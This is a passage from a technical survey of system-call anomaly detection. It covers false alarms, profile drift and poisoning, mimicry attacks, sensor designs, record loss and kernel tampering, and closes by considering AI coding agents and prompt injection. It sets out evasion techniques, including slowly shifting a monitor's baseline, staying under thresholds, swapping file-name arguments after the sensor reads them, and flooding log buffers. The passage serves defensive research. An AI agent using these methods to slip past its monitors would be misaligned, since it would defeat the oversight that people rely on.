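| Spreading risk scores along the graph | 3 | 109 |
| Combining several signals | 2 | 91 |
| Isolation forest, which scores how easily a case separates from the rest | 2 | 669 |
| Short event sequences (n-grams) | 2 | 15,000 |
| Anything new for a given process or file | 3 | 51,000 |
| Signals weighted by rarity | 0 | 12 to 20 |

None of the methods found any attack within a budget of ten alerts a day. They weren't designed for provenance data, so specialised detectors may do better. Even so, the sequence model did poorly, with 15,000 false alarms a day. It is the method in the table most like the lists of short call sequences.

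### Thresholds and missed attacks

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when several anomalies occur close together. Warrender's monitor did this by counting the mismatches in the last 20 windows.

A threshold high enough to ignore isolated unusual calls can also miss attacks, such as the decode attack on sendmail. With windows of ten calls, an operator who wants to ignore every isolated unusual call needs a threshold of at least 11 mismatches. The weakest recording of decode had only seven in total, so this threshold would miss it. Forrest and colleagues point out that an attacker can also stay below a threshold deliberately, by causing very few anomalies or spreading them over a long period.

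Some detectors set the threshold at the highest score among harmless validation data, which are data held back from training. This looks strict, but the resulting false-positive rate depends on how much validation data there is. Suppose there are *N* validation scores, and new harmless cases come from the same distribution. A new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the *N* + 1 scores, so it exceeds all the others with probability

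1/(*N* + 1).

To get the worked example's false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need 9,999 harmless sessions for validation alone. When Moon's group reduced the validation data for one trained detector and changed nothing else, the detector's median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

A threshold can also look better in a publication than it would in use. Moon's group inspected nine released detectors and found that four had used the test data's attack labels, which an operator doesn't have in advance, to choose a threshold or a version of the model.

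A detector can have a very low false-positive rate simply by flagging almost nothing. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five provenance detectors on an attack in a Windows sandbox, an isolated test machine. One of them, Orthrus, flagged about 1 in 10,000 harmless nodes, but only one of the 44 malicious nodes. That one correct alarm might be enough to start an investigation, but an analyst would have to reconstruct nearly the whole attack from it.

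### Why normal behaviour moves

Harmless activity often changes over time, which violates the formula's assumption that future activity will resemble the validation data. A software update can replace one system call with another, as one did for cp. An administrator may change a program's configuration, and new users may use it differently.

Incomplete training also causes false alarms, even if the program's behaviour never changes. Suppose a program has 100 harmless but rare behaviours, each of which occurs in one session in 1,000. A training set of 1,000 sessions will miss any one of them with probability 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 37%. About 37 will therefore be missing from the profile, and they will cause false alarms in nearly 4% of later sessions. With 3,000 training sessions, about five will be missing, and the false alarm rate will fall to about 0.5%.

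Xiao's group measured how much new behaviour appears outside the laboratory, using logs from two commercial security services with about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. For each process on a real host and in DARPA's E3 recordings, they counted the log entries that were absent from earlier data. In the DARPA data, over 96% of processes had less than 20% new entries. On the real host, only about 65% did, and about a fifth of processes had nothing but new entries.

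When harmless activity changed frequently, three of the five detectors had false-positive rates above 23%. Xiao and colleagues traced the false alarms to activities that were rare in training, entirely new, or familiar but changed in meaning. More training data would help with the rare activities, but it can't include software that nobody has installed yet.

### Continued learning and contaminated profiles

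A monitor that keeps updating its profile while in use can adapt to changing behaviour, but it can also learn to treat an attack as normal. For example, if it automatically adds every new call sequence to its list, it raises an alarm the first time an attacker uses a sequence and accepts that sequence from then on.

Gradual learning slows an attacker who is trying to change what a monitor treats as normal, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a monitor tracks a program's daily network connections, which average 20. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds the average by more than 10, and each day it moves the average a tenth of the way towards the new count. An attacker who jumps straight to 100 connections triggers an alarm, but one who makes 30 on the first day doesn't, and this raises the average to 21. The attacker can then add one connection each day and reach 100 on day 71 without an alarm.

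Suppose a harmless update permanently raises the normal count from 20 to 50. The monitor raises false alarms for 11 days before it adapts. If it moves the average halfway to the new count each day, the false alarms stop after two days, but the patient attacker reaches 100 connections on day 15. Leaving days with alarms out of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker never triggers an alarm and the monitor would never adapt to the update unless a person intervened.

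Emerald, a system from SRI, compares recent behaviour with a long-term record and gives more weight to recent data when updating that record. The continual updates let it follow a changing program, but Warrender and colleagues noted that an intruder could use them to shift Emerald's definition of normal.

Attacks can contaminate the initial profile too. Xiao's group found that attackers may have entered a system before anyone installed the detector, in which case the training logs already contain their activity. Hofmeyr and colleagues suggested watching a live system carefully during training, or collecting the data on an isolated machine that intruders can't reach. But an isolated mail server misses much of the outside mail that makes its behaviour varied.

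Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues mention another remedy, robust statistical methods that discard outliers from the training data. This works if the attack is rare in the logs and normal behaviour isn't. In the 1999 comparison, t-stide treated rare sequences from the training data as suspicious and had the most false alarms, which suggests that normal behaviour can be rare too.

### Is novelty the wrong target?

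In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning for network intrusion detection, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the more general objection that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity. It must treat everything else as suspect, which works only if those examples are close to complete. They also stressed that mistakes are unusually harmful in this field. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

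Xiao's results support the point about incomplete examples, and security teams seem to have reached a similar conclusion. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rule-based detection still dominates in practice and that security teams value rules they can interpret and tune.

Success at recognising known attacks doesn't carry over to new ones. Axelsson describes a large DARPA evaluation of signature-based detectors in which detection rates fell sharply for previously unknown attacks. Sommer and Paxson explain why anomaly detection is hard, but they don't offer an easier way to find an attack that nobody has described.

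For system-call monitoring, the best reply to Sommer and Paxson is to choose programs with narrower jobs. They wrote about network traffic, which mixes the activity of many programs and people. A name server does one job, and a few weeks of recording can capture nearly all of its normal behaviour. This doesn't work for programs with open-ended jobs. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), stide flagged 26 of 28 clean cases when monitoring AI agents. A later section covers such measurements.

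Separate profiles for each site also help. Xiao's group trained the five detectors on a real user's Windows computer and tested them on the sandbox. The average AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.87 after training on sandbox data, and one detector's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 83%. However, the group considered a separate detector on each of more than 15,000 machines too expensive to maintain.

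Some false alarms are useful. When Hofmeyr's group built a printing profile from the first 700 jobs at MIT, the remaining 2,066 jobs produced only six false alarms. Three came from attempts to print on a machine that lacked a file needed to reach the printing service, so the jobs probably never printed. An administrator would want to know about that, but it would be a distraction for a security analyst with 2,500 alarms to check.

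The remaining option is triage, in which a quicker check sorts the alarms before a person investigates them. Xiao's group used a broadly similar method to reduce false-positive rates from about 25% to about 10% and cut manual effort by two-thirds. In the worked example, suppose a further check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 25 false alarms and 8.8 real ones remain, so precision rises from 0.4% to 26%, while overall recall falls to 88%. A monitor can also respond to weak alarms without involving a person, for example by slightly delaying the process, as a later section explains.

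A further check that dismisses so many false alarms needs information other than the order of calls, such as whether an administrator installed an update that morning. Another model of call order would probably flag the same harmless sessions.

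## Mimicry: attacks that look normal to the monitor

Mimicry is harmful activity whose trace the monitor accepts as normal. An operator can reduce false alarms by making the monitor accept more traces, but attacks may leave some of those traces too. According to *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2006), Wagner and Dean first suggested mimicry attacks on program monitors in 2001. Researchers have demonstrated evasion since 2002.

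### Accepted traces and harmful traces

Take a monitor that raises an alarm at any departure from its normal profile. Let *N* be the set of traces it accepts, and *H* the set of traces that harmful executions can leave. The monitor misses exactly those attacks whose traces are in both sets:

missed attacks = *N* ∩ *H*.

Let *B* be the set of traces that harmless executions can leave. Some missed attacks leave traces outside *B*, which the monitor accepts only because its model generalises too far. One example is the impossible path through the example server. A stricter model could reject such a trace without causing a false alarm. If an attack's trace is in *B*, a monitor that rejects it will also reject harmless executions that leave the same trace, so the monitor has to record more information to tell them apart.

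Forrest and colleagues discuss two other kinds of evasion separately. An attack that stays below the alarm threshold departs from the normal profile, so a lower threshold would expose it. An attack that changes only the arguments produces a trace in *N* if the monitor records only names, but the attacker doesn't have to arrange the order of the calls. Forrest's group regard this second kind as an extension of mimicry in which the usual calls do the damage.

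Protecting the records from tampering does not defend against mimicry. Heinzl and Nissl (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of host intrusion detection, that the records can stay accurate throughout a mimicry attack.

### Two executions with one trace

The limit on detection follows from two premises:

1. The detector's verdict depends only on the trace.
2. Some harmful execution leaves the same trace as some harmless one.

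The detector must then treat both executions alike, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.

Suppose a program processes payments. In the two executions below, small letters are steps inside the program's own memory and capitals are system calls:

| Execution | Steps | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | a, P, b, Q | P, Q |
| Harmful | a, P, c, Q | P, Q |

In step b, the program confirms that a second person has approved the payment. In the harmful execution, an attacker makes the process run step c instead, which skips the confirmation. Neither step makes a system call, so the traces are identical.

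A neural network can't separate these executions any better than a list of sequences can. Either method gives the harmless and harmful executions the same score, and since ties count as half, the AUROC on such pairs is 0.5. Raising alarms at random doesn't help, because the detector would flag the same share of harmless payments as harmful ones. If 1,000 harmless sessions leave this trace for every attack that does, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be for an attack.

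The first premise fails if the detector has another source of information, such as a list of approved payments. Whether the second holds depends on the program and on what the monitor records. It is plausible for many attacks on whole systems, because intruders who use a machine's own administrative tools leave records that closely resemble ordinary administration, as Heinzl and Nissl note. It is less plausible if the attacker wants to start another program from a name server that normally never does so.

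*A Formal Framework for Program Anomaly Detection*, by Shu, Yao and Ryder, turns this into a measure. A full execution is every instruction the program carries out, and a trace is the part that the monitor records. The paper defines a detector's precision as the average number of full executions that share one accepted trace, so a lower number is better. This differs from the precision of alarms in earlier sections. If a program passes ten two-way branches between two system calls, up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 executions may share a trace. If the monitor also records the direction taken at one branch, at most 512 do.

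Adding probabilities to a model makes no difference on this measure. A hidden Markov model and a list of sequences may classify different executions as abnormal, but if both use only the names of the calls, neither can distinguish between executions that have the same names in the same order.

Shu and colleagues also proved that a detector able to separate any two executions must have the same computational power as the program it monitors. They argue that nobody can build one efficiently, because the number of normal executions is unlimited and the time needed to learn what is normal grows too fast. They conclude that an attacker can always construct a mimicry attack against a practical detector. This conclusion seems too strong, because they show that some executions will share a trace, but not that one of them will achieve what a particular attacker wants.

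### Accepting fewer traces

One remedy is to make *N* smaller, for example by using a longer window or by storing whole sequences instead of lookahead pairs. One lesson Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues draw from their survey is that short sequences are easier to bypass than long ones.

A stricter monitor raises more false alarms, and the increase varies between programs. *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* reports that switching sendmail from pairs to whole sequences of six calls cut the number of accepted sequences from about 396 million to 5,230 and raised false alarms by about 60%, whereas the same switch on `named` multiplied false alarms by about 35. These figures don't show how many attacks each change would prevent, since most of the rejected sequences may have been useless to an attacker.

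To reduce false alarms, the same study tried comparing only a random selection of the positions in a long window. This also keeps part of the model secret, so an attacker who doesn't know the selection has to match the whole window. Finding the selection by trial and error might take thousands of attempts, which would probably alert an administrator. However, none of these changes helps if the attack leaves exactly the same trace as a complete normal run.

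Learning from normal runs also makes *N* smaller than deriving the model from the program's code, because a model derived from code permits features that nobody uses. In tests that Inoue and Somayaji cite, a system-call monitor detected the use of a back door in the remote login program ssh. The back door was already in the program during training, but nobody used it then, so its calls weren't in the profile. A model derived from that copy's code would have treated the back door as legitimate.

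### Recording more about each call

The other remedy is to record more, so that executions that used to leave the same trace leave different ones. If the payment program's monitor also recorded which internal steps ran, it could tell b from c. Sharif, Singh and colleagues (2007) proved that for any model of system-call sequences, the same kind of program analysis can produce a more precise model based on control flow, the order in which the program's own code runs. They also proved that combining the two kinds of model has no fundamental advantage over using the simpler control-flow models alone.

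Models of system-call arguments can also help detect mimicry. Inoue and Somayaji report that models from Kruegel's group detected one published mimicry attack, because disguised attacks often contain calls with odd arguments.

Recording more takes computing time. Shu and colleagues cite evidence that tracing a program's internal activity can more than double its running time, but industry usually tolerates a slowdown of at most 5%. They knew of no commercial product that did more than model the order of system calls.

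It can also require more training. Inoue and Somayaji estimate how many different items each kind of model has to distinguish. Let *c* be the number of different system calls, *w* the window length, *a* the number of addresses that make system calls, *n* the number of places that start a function leading to one, and *h* the greatest depth of the call stack:

| Model | Possible items | With *c* = 40, *w* = 6, *a* = 200, *n* = 100, *h* = 5 |
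|---|---|---|
| Program locations | *ac* | 8,000 |
| Lookahead pairs | *wc*<sup>2</sup> | 9,600 |
| Full call stack | *cn*<sup>*h*</sup> | 400 billion |

The numbers in the last column are illustrative. A real program would produce a tiny fraction of the 400 billion, but a trained profile has to include those that occur in normal use. Inoue and Somayaji thought that false-positive rates roughly followed these sizes, though they found this hard to establish from published results. VtPath's file-transfer test is a counterexample, since recording the call stack caused no additional false alarms there.

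Mimicry can also evade detectors that use provenance graphs, which record links between processes and files. Heinzl and Nissl cite a study in which it evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing what the attacks achieved. Two newer detectors did better on the same kind of test. *ProvAgent* (2026), which learns what is normal for each identity on a system, reports stable detection on a version of the CADETS recordings altered for the test. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), which combines several views of the graph, reports that its overall accuracy fell modestly but the malicious activity remained detectable. Both were tested with an evasion method published before they existed, so the results are weaker evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who knows how they work.

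### How much a model leaves open

Giffin's group compared models by their average branching factor, which is the average number of calls that a monitor would accept next. Canella, Dorn and colleagues measured something similar for modern Linux programs in *SFIP* (2022). Their compiler works out which system calls can directly follow each other and where in the program each call can come from. The kernel terminates the program if it breaks either rule. A false alarm would shut down working software, so the model has to permit every pair of calls that the code allows.

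Without protection, any of the 357 system calls in the Linux version they used could come next. A simpler Linux facility, seccomp, can restrict a program to a list of calls that it needs. The new model reduces the choice further by using the previous call:

| Program | Calls on the list | Permitted next, on average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | 108 | 66 | 39% |
| mutool, for PDF files | 61 | 32 | 48% |
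| ffmpeg, for video | 56 | 48 | 13% |
| coreutils, average of 103 utilities | 27 | 16 | 42% |
| busybox, average of 398 utilities | 25 | 16 | 36% |

Across the six programs tested, the model permitted 90.9% fewer next calls than an unprotected system and 38.6% fewer than seccomp. Most of the reduction therefore comes from listing the calls the program uses. For nginx, that list removes 249 of the 357 possible next calls, and the order of calls removes another 42.

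The reductions compound over several calls. If every call in nginx had 66 permitted successors, there would be about 287,000 possible three-call continuations, compared with 1.26 million under the list alone. That still leaves an attacker many options, but the rule about locations restricts them further, so that on average a given call in nginx can come from only 3 places instead of 318.

Both checks together slowed nginx by about 1.5% and ffmpeg by 1.8%, well under the 5% that industry tolerates. A monitor can evidently record more without slowing the program much if it records only when the program makes a system call.

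These averages don't show whether the permitted calls are dangerous. A list of 16 calls that includes one harmful call may be more useful to an attacker than a list of 66 harmless ones. So Canella and colleagues also tested their system against an attack on a real flaw in BusyBox. The attack tried to start a shell at a point where the model permitted 21 calls. The call for starting a program wasn't among them, so the kernel stopped the attack. They say their system makes mimicry significantly harder but not impossible.

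### What the attacker needs

Forrest and colleagues argued that a successful attack requires both a gap in the model and precise knowledge of the normal profile on the target machine. The MIT and New Mexico profiles of lpr shared only a minority of their sequences, so an attack tailored to one site might cause mismatches at the other. Inoue and Somayaji were less optimistic and described a program's normal profile as easy to obtain. Anyone can run the program and record a profile, but that profile may differ from the target machine's. Forrest's group acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much protection these differences give in practice.

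The mimicry that Forrest and colleagues discuss also requires the attacker to get new code running inside the monitored process, which many flaws don't allow. That code may have to be long. In one published example, the disguised attack made 17 times as many system calls as the original. The attacker must also keep up the disguise for as long as they use the process.

Breaking in may itself cause an alarm. The attacker can't start mimicking normal behavior until they have some control of the process, and the steps they take to get it often cause anomalies. A monitor that responds quickly might therefore stop the attack before the mimicry starts.

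Attack methods had become more sophisticated, and Forrest and colleagues nevertheless conceded that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any system-call monitor if the monitor is the only defence. They didn't know how feasible this was on systems that also protect memory, for example by placing code and data at unpredictable addresses. One commercial product based on their method had a separate layer to prevent code injection, so that attackers would have no opportunity for this kind of mimicry.

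Inoue and Somayaji thought that researchers paid too much attention to mimicry. Of the successful attacks in the 1996 experiments, only the syslog buffer overflow could reasonably have used mimicry. The others exploited coding errors and dangerous features already in the programs, and a code-based model would have missed those attacks. They also argued that false alarms and the need for training had done more than mimicry to keep anomaly detectors out of use. Their point about priorities is fair, but the 1996 attacks are weak evidence of how attackers would behave if such monitors were common, because nobody had a reason to evade them then.

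One proposed defense is to run several simple monitors that each record something different. If the monitors accept the sets *N*<sub>1</sub>, *N*<sub>2</sub> and *N*<sub>3</sub>, an attack escapes only if its traces fall within all three. But three monitors that each flag 1% of harmless sessions could together flag up to 3%, so each has to flag fewer sessions than it would alone. The benefit is also smaller if the monitors record similar things, because an attack that looks normal to one will then probably look normal to the others.

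## How system calls are recorded, and what the recording misses

Every model in the earlier sections depends on a sensor, the software that records the calls. If the sensor drops a call or records the wrong file name, the detector judges a trace that the program never produced. Sensors differ mainly in where they read a call on its way through the kernel. Suppose a web server opens a page with `openat`:

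1. The server puts the number of the call in one processor register and the address of the file name in another. The name itself stays in the server's own memory.
2. A special instruction transfers control to the kernel, which looks up the number in the system-call table and runs the matching kernel function.
3. That function copies the file name into the kernel's memory.
4. It finds the file and checks whether the server may open it.
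5. It returns the result, and the server continues.

### Stopping the program at each call

The tool strace uses ptrace, a system call designed for debuggers. Through ptrace, one process, the tracer, asks the kernel to stop another, here the server, whenever the server enters or leaves a system call. While the server is stopped, the tracer can read its registers and memory (*Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows*, 2024), so it gets the arguments at step 2 and the result at step 5.

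Stopping a process at every system call slows it down. *SysComb* (2026) timed `getpid`, a call that requires almost no work from the kernel, at 166 nanoseconds normally and about 12,000 under ptrace. *strace wow much syscall* (Gregg, 2014) tested a worst case, a program that copied 512,000 bytes one at a time. The program took 0.10 seconds alone and 46 seconds under strace, or about 45 extra microseconds for each `read` or `write`. Gregg had set strace to show only `accept`, a call the program never made, but the process still stopped at every call. A program that mostly computes would slow down far less, and a seccomp filter can limit the stops to relevant calls.

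*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) notes that ptrace is the only option in some restricted containers, where the user has no access to the host. But a process can have only one tracer, so a malicious process can block the monitor by taking that slot itself.

### Recording inside the kernel

The Linux audit system is part of the kernel. An administrator loads rules that list which system calls to record. The kernel queues a record of each matching call, and a background program called auditd writes the records to disk. The operator has to trust the kernel and everyone with root access, since root can change the rules or stop auditd.

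The reported slowdown from recording system calls varies widely. *Ellipsis* (2022) measured a delay of up to almost 100 microseconds for an audited `getpid` call, but at most 1 microsecond if the rules excluded the call. In *APTSHIELD* (2021), turning auditd on lowered a general benchmark score by only about 0.3%. These results are compatible because the slowdown depends on how many calls match the rules. A small delay can also mean that records are being lost. In the *Ellipsis* test, the delay fell to at most 20 microseconds when the queue was full and the kernel discarded the record.

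A kernel module, such as the one used by the tracing tool LTTng, is code that an administrator loads into the running kernel. It can read nearly everything in the kernel without stopping the traced program. The operator has to trust the module completely, because a mistake in it can crash the machine or corrupt its memory. A module also depends on internal details of one kernel version and needs adapting for others. The original pH went further and patched the kernel's source code. *Host-Based Anomaly Detection with Extended BPF* (Findlay, 2020) reports that pH added about 1.9 microseconds to a system call on 2002 hardware.

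eBPF is a Linux facility that runs small checked programs inside the kernel. Before one loads, a component called the verifier examines it and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and use memory safely. An eBPF program can attach to the start or end of a system call, or to almost any function within the kernel. It runs whenever a process reaches that point, and it puts a record in a buffer for an ordinary program to collect. By default only privileged users can load eBPF programs. The operator still has to trust the verifier, which Findlay describes as more than 10,000 lines of code with some bugs of its own.

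### Changing the file name after the check

A sensor that reads the arguments at step 2 can record the wrong file. The register holds only an address, and the name at that address can change before the kernel copies it at step 3. An attacker can exploit this with two threads in the same process. The first calls `openat` with the address of the name `index.html`, and the sensor records that name. The second overwrites the name with `/etc/shadow` before the kernel copies it, so the kernel opens the password file. The models of call arguments described earlier would not flag the recorded name.

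Houssel's group counted 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, of which 282 take at least one such address. The address leads to a file name or file handle in 96 of these calls, and to a network address in 8. The time between the two steps is short, but an attacker can lengthen it, for example by making the kernel wait for the page of memory that contains the name.

Security hooks avoid this problem because the kernel has its own copy of the name by the time it reaches them. These hooks are points deeper in the kernel, around step 4, where Linux calls its security modules to check whether an operation is allowed. An eBPF program placed last at a hook also runs only for operations that all the other security modules have allowed. A sensor at the system call has to attach at both the start and the end to record whether the operation succeeded.

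Houssel and colleagues measured the extra processor time for three workloads: 50,000 web connections, 50,000 new files and 50,000 runs of a small command.

| Where the eBPF program attaches | Connections | Files | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the system call, fastest method | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| Start of the system call, slowest method | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Security hook | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
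| Start and end of the function that runs the hook, fastest method | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |

The last two rows include the overhead of recording the outcome, but the first two do not. Each test recorded only one kind of event, such as the creation of a file, so a sensor that records every call would add more overhead.

Hooks suit argument checks and provenance graphs better than models of call order. Several system calls can lead to the same hook, so a profile of call sequences wouldn't work on a record of hooks. Hooks may also miss some activity. A check of Linux 4.3 found no hooks for some ways of moving data, including certain operations on pipes, and later kernels have added only some of the missing hooks.

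Some activity doesn't appear as ordinary calls at any of these points, such as when a program changes a file through memory it shares with the kernel.

### Tying a call to a container or session

An analyst also needs to know whose call it was, so sensors usually store the process ID and user account with each record. Since every process has a parent, the records of process starts form a tree. If a login session starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python starts an upload program, the analyst can trace the upload back to the login.

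The tree can be wrong or incomplete. Linux reuses process numbers, so the sensor should also record start times to tell apart processes that had the same number. If the Python program asks a scheduling service to run the upload an hour later, the upload's parent in the tree is the service, and nothing links the upload to the session.

Containers make process IDs and file paths ambiguous. A container is a group of processes that uses the host's kernel but has its own view of the system, which Linux creates with namespaces. The same process may have ID 1 inside its container and 4312 on the host. The path `/etc/passwd` inside the container usually leads to a different file from the same path outside. A sensor therefore has to record which namespace each process ID or path belongs to.

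A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose memory and processor time the kernel can limit. A new process starts in its parent's group, and container tools such as Docker and Podman give each container its own group. The group's number therefore shows which container a call came from, without reconstruction of the process tree.

Since Linux 6.0, an eBPF program at a security hook can also attach to a single control group. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and recorded only one. On the workload of small commands, attaching the program to that container's control group added 0.45% overhead. Running it for both containers added 0.85% when the unwanted events were discarded inside the kernel, and 1.66% when they were filtered out afterwards. Sessions that share a container also share its control group number, so to tell them apart, the operator has to start each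 session in its own control group.

### ebpH, a 1990s profile on a modern sensor

Findlay used eBPF to rebuild pH, the New Mexico group's monitor based on lookahead pairs. The new version, ebpH, keeps one profile for each program file. It identifies each file by its storage device and its number on that device, so two different programs called `ls` get separate profiles.

In ebpH, a profile is a table with one row and one column for every system call. Each cell has eight bits, one for each distance between two calls. If `write` comes two positions after `open`, ebpH sets the second bit in the cell for that pair. With 400 system calls, the table takes 160,000 bytes, and ebpH keeps two per program. The entire 1998 profile of sendmail took about 9,000 bytes. Findlay accepted the larger size because eBPF restricts how programs can allocate memory.

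At the end of each call, ebpH updates its record of the process's last nine calls and looks up the resulting pairs of calls in the profile. Once a profile stops changing, it must stay unchanged for a week before ebpH treats it as normal and reports mismatches. After a mismatch, ebpH returns the profile to training and may then add the rest of an attack to it.

Signals needed special treatment, as they do in models derived from code. If a program normally makes the calls A, B, C, D and its signal handler makes F and G, the trace may be A, F, G, B, C, D in one run and A, B, C, F, G, D in another. Each new position creates new pairs of calls, so the profile takes much longer to stabilize. When a signal arrives, ebpH sets the current sequence aside and starts an empty one for the handler, then resumes the original sequence when the handler finishes.

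To demonstrate detection, Findlay wrote a program that prints one line, or two if the user adds an argument. Findlay shortened ebpH's waiting period from a week to three seconds. ebpH learned the program's one-line behavior, then flagged the second `write` call when the program printed two lines. This confirms that the mechanism works, but Findlay left a security analysis to future work, so the thesis has no detection rate for real attacks.

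The speed measurements are more thorough. ebpH added about 0.36 microseconds to a simple call. For `getppid`, which normally takes 0.058 microseconds, that is over 600% more, but compiling a Linux kernel took only 1% longer. The system never crashed during development. Unlike pH, ebpH couldn't delay suspicious processes, a response covered in a later section.

### Rule engines

Falco, an open-source monitor, uses the same kinds of kernel events but compares them with written rules. A simple rule might have this condition:

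`evt.type = execve and container.id != host and proc.name in (bash, sh)`

The first part selects events in which a process runs a new program. The second limits the rule to containers, since Falco labels processes outside them `host`. The third requires the new program to be one of two common shells. The rest of the rule sets the alarm's priority and message, which can include the container's name and the full command. If an intruder breaks into a containerised web server and opens a shell, Falco raises an alarm that an analyst can understand immediately.

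The rule works without training, but it doesn't account for what this container usually does. If a maintenance script starts `bash` every night, Falco raises an alarm every night until someone writes an exception, whereas a learned profile would include the script after a few nights. An intruder can also avoid the rule by running Python instead of a shell. If the server has never started Python before, a learned profile would probably show a mismatch. Neither method helps much if the program normally starts shells, which is one reason to test Falco separately on AI agents, as a later section describes.

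Rules are also only as reliable as the recorded arguments. Houssel and colleagues found that 30 of the 41 system calls named in Falco's attack signatures take at least one memory address that an attacker could use to change an argument after the sensor reads it.

### Records lost under load

Between the kernel and the program that writes the log there is a buffer of limited size. Suppose the machine produces *a* records per second, the logger can handle *d*, and the buffer holds *B*. If *a* is greater than *d*, the buffer fills after *B*/(*a* − *d*) seconds, and from then on the share of records lost is

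1 − *d*/*a*.

If a system produces 500,000 records a second, the logger can process 200,000 a second, and the buffer holds 300,000, the buffer fills in one second. After that, 60% of new records are lost. A buffer ten times as large only delays the losses until ten seconds have passed.

Measured losses can be worse than that. Houssel's group tested four systems that build provenance graphs, and in most workloads they lost 90% to 100% of the events that the group counted. A fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it writes out a plain stream of events and leaves the graph for later. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, put heavier loads on eAudit, their own logger Nitro, and QuickLog2, which extends the Linux audit system:

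| Logger | Simulated mail server | File search | Compiling a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0% |

These were stress tests with 16 threads, and most computers are less busy. However, even small losses can cause false alarms in a model of call order. If a sensor loses 1% of records at random, about 5% of the six-call windows in the log span a gap, and each may look like a sequence the program has never produced. If it loses 30%, about 83% of the windows span a gap. Real losses tend to come in bursts, which affect fewer windows. In a rule engine, lost records can cause missed alarms instead, because a rule that looks for an `execve` call cannot match if the record of that call is lost.

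An intruder can also cause losses on purpose by running a process that makes harmless calls as fast as it can. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) calls such a process a super producer. Its remedy, NoDrop, processes the records on the same processor core as the program that caused them, instead of sending them all to one central process. NoDrop's overhead averaged 6.6%, lower than the recorder Sysdig's, and the overhead didn't grow when a super producer was running. A sensor can also reserve buffer space for important calls such as `execve`, and number its records so that the operator can at least find the gaps.

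### When the intruder controls the kernel

An intruder with root access can stop the logger, unload its eBPF programs and edit the log. The calls that led to root access should already be recorded, but many loggers briefly queue new records before writing them to disk, and a quick intruder can alter them in the queue.

Zhao and colleagues designed Nitro to expose tampering with these records. Before the record of each call leaves the kernel, Nitro uses a secret key to update a short code that depends on all the records so far. It then derives a new key and overwrites the old one. An intruder who becomes root finds only the current key, which can't produce valid codes for earlier records. An auditor who has kept the first key on another machine can recompute the codes and detect a change.

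This makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent it. The intruder can still destroy the log and sign false records from then on. An intruder who modifies the kernel may not need to touch the log. For example, they can replace an entry in the system-call table so that the kernel runs their function at step 2, and the sensor may then record a false result or nothing.

Detecting this requires checking the kernel as well as programs. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft that was open for comment until 31 August 2026, proposes a common design for these checks. Attestation gives a remote party evidence of what software a machine is running. According to MITRE, most current methods do this only at startup, so they miss anything that happens later. The draft applies to workloads in trusted execution environments, where the hardware protects a program's memory even from the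 host's operating system.

The specification, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), recommends collecting new evidence every 60 seconds by default. For the kernel, this includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the system-call table, to compare with the one taken at startup, and a list of loaded modules, to compare with an approved list. For each process, it includes how often the process makes each type of system call, to compare with a learned baseline. This baseline is a normal profile, but it ignores the order of the calls. If the kernel check fails, the organisation relying on the machine withdraws its trust, for example by cutting off access to encryption keys.

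The checks could miss an intruder who changes the system-call table and restores it within the minute, because both fingerprints could still be correct. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that mimicry can evade the learned baseline. They warn that an intruder can redirect kernel functions without changing the table, by using some of the same attachment points as eBPF sensors. Finding these redirections requires listing every active attachment and comparing the list with the expected one. The draft recommends this for full coverage and requires products that leave it out to disclose the gap.

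## AI agents as programs with broad privileges

Profiles of normal behavior suited Unix server programs because those programs were dangerous and had narrow jobs. A coding agent is also dangerous, because it usually runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, and it reads web pages and files that strangers may have written. But its job changes with every request, so it's unclear what its profile should contain.

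### The premises of 1996

The first premise, that a program's calls are locally consistent, is partly true of an agent. An agent does most of its work by starting other programs, such as git or a test runner, whose code is fixed. A profile of git from one project will probably fit the next, but the agent may run different programs, in a different order and on different files. Many of the commands also run through a shell or Python, which can make almost any system call, depending on the script.

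A single profile for every program the agent starts would be too permissive. Forrest and colleagues estimated that sendmail's profile covered only about 0.00005% of the possible patterns of six calls, and traces of other programs contained many mismatches with it. An agent might run dozens of programs in a week. Each one adds its patterns to the merged profile, and an attacker can use any of them without causing a mismatch.

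The second premise, that an attack produces unusual short sequences, may not hold for agents. The signs expected in 1996 were rare errors, replaced program code and new processes. A prompt injection needn't cause either of the first two, and agents routinely start new processes. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a session in which an agent ran five shell commands in ten seconds. The user saw a single reply, but the trace contained 64 `execve` calls.

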